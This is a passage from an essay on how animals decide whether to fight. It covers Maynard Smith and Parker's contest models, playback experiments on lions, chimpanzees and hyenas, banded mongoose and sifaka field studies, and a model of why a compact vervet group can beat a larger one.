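A second strategy, in which the larger animal gives way, can also be stable. If an injury means 4 fewer offspring, a fight reduces the larger animal's offspring by 0.25 on average, so it would do best to leave if smaller animals always escalated. Maynard Smith and Parker call this strategy paradoxical and doubt that it occurs in nature. It requires severe injuries and a size difference that both animals can see clearly but that poorly predicts who would win. Whenever it is stable, the ordinary strategy is too, and they think the ordinary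 one is more likely to evolve.

### What the animals can see

If neither animal could tell which was larger, the stable strategy would be to escalate half the time, given that an injury lowers an animal's payoff by 2. A quarter of meetings would end in a fight, and the average payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

Animals can do better than this without judging size perfectly. In one version of the model, they judge relative size correctly two times in three, and the larger animal always wins a fight. Escalating against rivals that look smaller and displaying against those that look larger is still stable as long as the harm from an injury is between about 0.2 and 18 times the value of winning. But two animals sometimes fight because each judges itself to be the larger.

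Animals therefore benefit from looking large. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, a trait that exaggerates an animal's size, such as a thick mane, can always spread if its bearers behave according to their true size and others can't detect the bluff. They expect selection to favour animals that can detect it, which would limit bluffing.

Animals can also learn about each other by fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams that butt heads in rounds. Winning the contest adds 10 to a ram's score, and losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each ram knows how unequal the match is but not which of them is stronger.

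| Stronger ram's chance of winning each round | When a ram gives up |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | After losing the first round |
| 85–90% | After losing the second round |
| 70–80% | After losing the third round |
| 50% | 28% after the first round, 72% after the fourth |

The rams accept more damage when they are more closely matched. Wild sheep behave roughly this way. According to Valerius Geist's research, which Maynard Smith and Parker cite, a strange ram joining a group gets its rank partly from its relative horn size, and only rams of about equal size fight.

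Differences that have little to do with strength can also settle contests. Male swallowtail butterflies in California hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally retreats from the occupant. A researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They had a long, damaging fight, presumably because each behaved as the owner.

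Weaker animals may also be able to choose whom they meet. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated a ranked population of 20 playing a version of the Hawk-Dove game. When individuals met at random and rank gave a large advantage, the top half learned to always be aggressive and the bottom half learned to always give way. When individuals could choose whom to visit, they avoided the most powerful, and at most about a fifth became aggressive in every meeting.

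### Groups that listen before they fight

A group's strength depends partly on its numbers, and many animals can judge a rival group's numbers by ear. In a playback experiment, researchers play the calls of strangers from a loudspeaker hidden near a group. They vary the apparent number of intruders and watch whether the group approaches.

Huang's *Lion vocalization behaviour in territorial engagements* summarises a 1994 experiment in Tanzania by Karen McComb, Craig Packer and Anne Pusey. Female lions approached more slowly and less often when they heard more intruders, and were more likely to approach when their own group was larger. According to *The Lion's Roar*, an account of this research, females approached only when they outnumbered the intruders by about two to one. Otherwise they stayed where they were or roared for help, which could improve the odds.

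Male lions are much bolder. Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995), in *Cooperation in male lions*, found that resident males approached the loudspeaker every time two or more of them were present. Even a lone male that heard three intruders approached in five of eight trials. The sample is small, but the results don't fit a simple rule that the outnumbered side retreats.

Higher stakes could explain the difference. In the Hawk-Dove game, an animal with a 25% chance of winning should still fight if winning is worth more than three times the cost of injury. *The Lion's Roar* reports that a male's success against an intruding coalition can decide whether he ever reproduces. Females compete for long-term ownership of a territory, and their encounters more often end in a chase than an attack.

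Chimpanzees travel in parties whose membership keeps changing, so a few animals can run into a much larger party of neighbours. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which researchers played a recording of a single strange male's long-distance call. Only parties with at least three adult males approached. Combined with mathematical models, the results suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their rivals by at least 1.5 to 1.

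*Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* finds that a model based on Lanchester's square law predicts when chimpanzees are willing to enter a contest. When three males face two, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, their relative strength under the law is 9 to 4, the squares of their numbers.

Chimpanzees behave similarly towards real neighbours. At Taï in Ivory Coast and Ngogo in Uganda, border patrols that approached intruders tended to be larger and include more adult males than patrols that retreated. Spotted hyenas also pay attention to numbers. In *Numerical assessment and individual call discrimination by wild spotted hyaenas*, researchers played the calls of one, two or three strangers, and the hyenas became more vigilant when they heard several.

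### Even matches and easy victims

Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis implies that the worst fights happen between near equals, because a clear difference settles the contest early. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts the opposite for some group-living animals. It holds that a group attacks when it greatly outnumbers its victims, because it then runs little risk.

The square law gives an idea of how much the risk falls. A group of 10 would lose more than 5 of its own in a fight to the finish against 9 equally good fighters, but only about 0.2 against 2.

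The main evidence for this hypothesis comes from wild chimpanzees. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings between groups, and the escalation of violence more generally, typically depend on an imbalance of power. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* draws the same conclusion and compares chimpanzees with humans in premodern warfare.

The two predictions are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the weaker side can escape. In the Hawk-Dove game, a retreating animal escapes unharmed, so a very unequal contest ends without a fight. A lone chimpanzee surrounded by a patrol can't escape, and its attackers may benefit from removing a rival as well as from taking territory. A small party may therefore be killed if it doesn't hear a large one in time to retreat.

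Banded mongooses, which live in groups of roughly 10 to 30 adults, fit neither prediction well. Fights between groups cause at least 10% of adult deaths with an identifiable cause. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (Rayner, Green and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 633 contests in Uganda over 21 years to examine whether groups that escalate from threats to biting and wrestling compare themselves with their rivals or judge only their own strength.

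Physical fights should be more likely when the eventual loser has many males, whether groups compare their strength with their rival's or judge only their own. If they compare, fights should also be less likely when the winner has many males, because a weak group that faces a strong one soon gives up. If they judge only their own strength, more males in the winning group shouldn't make a fight less likely.

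In the 253 contests with good enough records, the odds of a physical fight rose by about 68% with each standard deviation increase in the number of males in the losing group. More males in the winning group also seemed to raise the odds, though not significantly, whereas the odds should have fallen if groups were comparing themselves with their rivals. Rayner and colleagues conclude that the mongooses judge their own strength, perhaps because assessing a rival in the moments before a fight is too difficult or dangerous.

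The records don't show which group escalated first, so a small group may have been defending itself in a fight it would rather have avoided. Most deaths seem to occur when several attackers overwhelm an isolated mongoose. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis may therefore explain which mongooses die better than which contests turn violent.

### Location against numbers

Retreating from a larger group makes sense only if larger groups usually win. In *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of wild animals and found that larger groups usually won in 25 of them.

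| | Studies | Larger groups won more often |
|---|---|---|
| Contests over territory | 20 | 16 |
| Contests over a resource such as a fruit tree | 13 | 9 |
| All | 33 | 25 |

Seven of the remaining studies found no effect of size, and in one, on vervet monkeys, the smaller group won more often. The review counts each study only as a yes or a no, so it can't show how large the advantage is. Experience can also add to a group's strength. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, found that a banded mongoose group's chance of winning depended most on its number of males and the age of its oldest male, who has usually had the most practice at fighting.

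In Verreaux's sifakas, which are lemurs from Madagascar, location seems to matter more than group size. Koch, Signer and colleagues (2016), in *The role of the residence-effect on the outcome of intergroup encounters*, followed eight neighbouring groups of three to eight animals for two years. They put a GPS logger on one animal in each group and recorded an encounter whenever two groups came within 42 metres of each other. They counted the group that stayed in the area for the next hour as the winner.

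The loggers recorded 759 encounters, of which 624 had a winner. A group was more likely to win the more the encounter area overlapped with the part of its range it had used most in the previous month. Relative group size had no significant effect. In only 2 of the 13 pairs of neighbours did one group win significantly more often than the other.

Koch and colleagues suggest that residents fight harder because they have more to lose. They also suggest that subordinate sifakas free ride, so a group's size is a poor guide to how many of its members fight.

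The study's definition of a winner weakens this result. A group tends to stay in the area it is already using, whether or not it has just beaten anyone, so some of these "victories" may only reflect where the group was living that month. The evidence against an effect of group size is also inconclusive. The estimate is compatible with each extra member raising the odds of winning by as much as 15%, which would about double the odds for a group with five more members than its rival.

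### How a smaller group can win

To explain the exception in vervet monkeys, Gareta García and colleagues studied wild groups in South Africa. Larger groups were more spread out. A group of about 21 monkeys was most often 20 to 50 metres across, while one of about 51 was most often more than 100 metres across. In 71 encounters between groups, the more compact group was more likely to win. Spread was scored on four levels, and a group's odds of winning fell by about 40% for each level it was more spread out than its rival.

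These data come from only four groups, and 50 of the 71 encounters involved the smallest one. If that group won for some other reason, such as having an unusually aggressive member, the data would still make compactness look like the cause. Gareta García and colleagues therefore use the data mainly to motivate a model.

In the model, a typical tree feeds 10 monkeys. A larger group has to spread over several trees, so it is harder to assemble when another group contests one of them. The total effort of assembling rises by 5 at around 10, 20, 30 and 40 members. If the group wins, all its members share the tree equally, whether or not they fought. Each member's chance of joining the fight is proportional to its share of the food minus its share of the assembling effort.

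Multiplying that chance by the number of members gives the expected number of fighters:

willingness × (number of members the tree can feed − total assembling cost).

The table uses the highest willingness in the paper's examples, which is 1.

| Members | Members the tree can feed | Total assembling cost | Chance that a member joins | Expected fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 99% | 5.0 |
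| 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 93% | 7.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 4.4 | 47% | 5.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.5 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The model assumes that the side with more fighters is more likely to win, but larger groups don't always have more fighters. A group of 8 has more than a group of 20, so it has the advantage. Groups of 5 and 15 have the same number and are evenly matched, and a group of 25 doesn't fight at all.

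Equal sharing gives the smaller group an advantage only when assembling has a cost. Without that cost, every group of 10 or more would send the same number of fighters, because each extra member would reduce everyone's readiness to join just enough to cancel that member's contribution. The boat owners with rising marginal costs had even odds for a similar reason.

A richer prize favors the larger group again. If the contested tree could feed 30 monkeys and assembling were as difficult as before, the group of 20 would send 12.5 fighters and the group of 8 still only 7.4. The result would also weaken if high-ranking monkeys could keep most of the food, because they would have good reason to fight whatever the size of their group.

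In this model, each monkey decides whether to join a fight by comparing the food with the effort of getting there. It doesn't react to the rival group, whatever that group's size. When a large group sends few fighters, it isn't trying to make its rival do the same.

### Holding back to change a rival's behaviour

Natural selection could favour strategic restraint even if no animal intends to make its rival fight less. But a simpler explanation for most of this evidence is that the smaller animal is discouraged when a larger one escalates, so it leaves.

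Playback experiments can't separate the two, because a loudspeaker plays the same calls whether the listeners charge or hide. They do suggest that seeming weak can be dangerous. Lions and chimpanzees are more likely to approach when they outnumber the callers, so a small group that made itself sound even smaller might attract an attack. In the islands dispute, by contrast, the strong side cut its patrols when the weak side did. The comparison is loose, because the number of callers indicates a group's strength, not its effort.

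If banded mongooses do ignore their rivals' strength, a small group would gain even less by visibly holding back, unless its rivals respond to its behaviour rather than its size.

Nomadic male lions come closer to restraint that works by influencing others. Grinnell and McComb show in *Roaring and social communication in African lions* that males without a territory don't roar, even though roaring would probably help them stay in touch with companions and attract mates. Roaring could also lead the territory's owners to attack them. The nomads avoid provoking a stronger side by staying silent and hidden, whereas an underdog that moves first has to be seen.

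Peaceful meetings between groups are common too. Grueter and Pozzi (2025), in *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, found reports of tolerant or friendly encounters in 68 primate species, and these were the usual kind of encounter in 22 of them. They list several things that can make peace easier, including group size, how food is distributed and whether the groups know each other. A peaceful meeting may therefore mean only that there was little to fight over.

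Seychelles warblers are small birds that defend territories. Males with related or familiar neighbours gained weight because they needed less energy to defend their borders. Both sides appear to save effort, but the saving depends on kinship or familiarity and doesn't require one neighbour to be weaker than the other.
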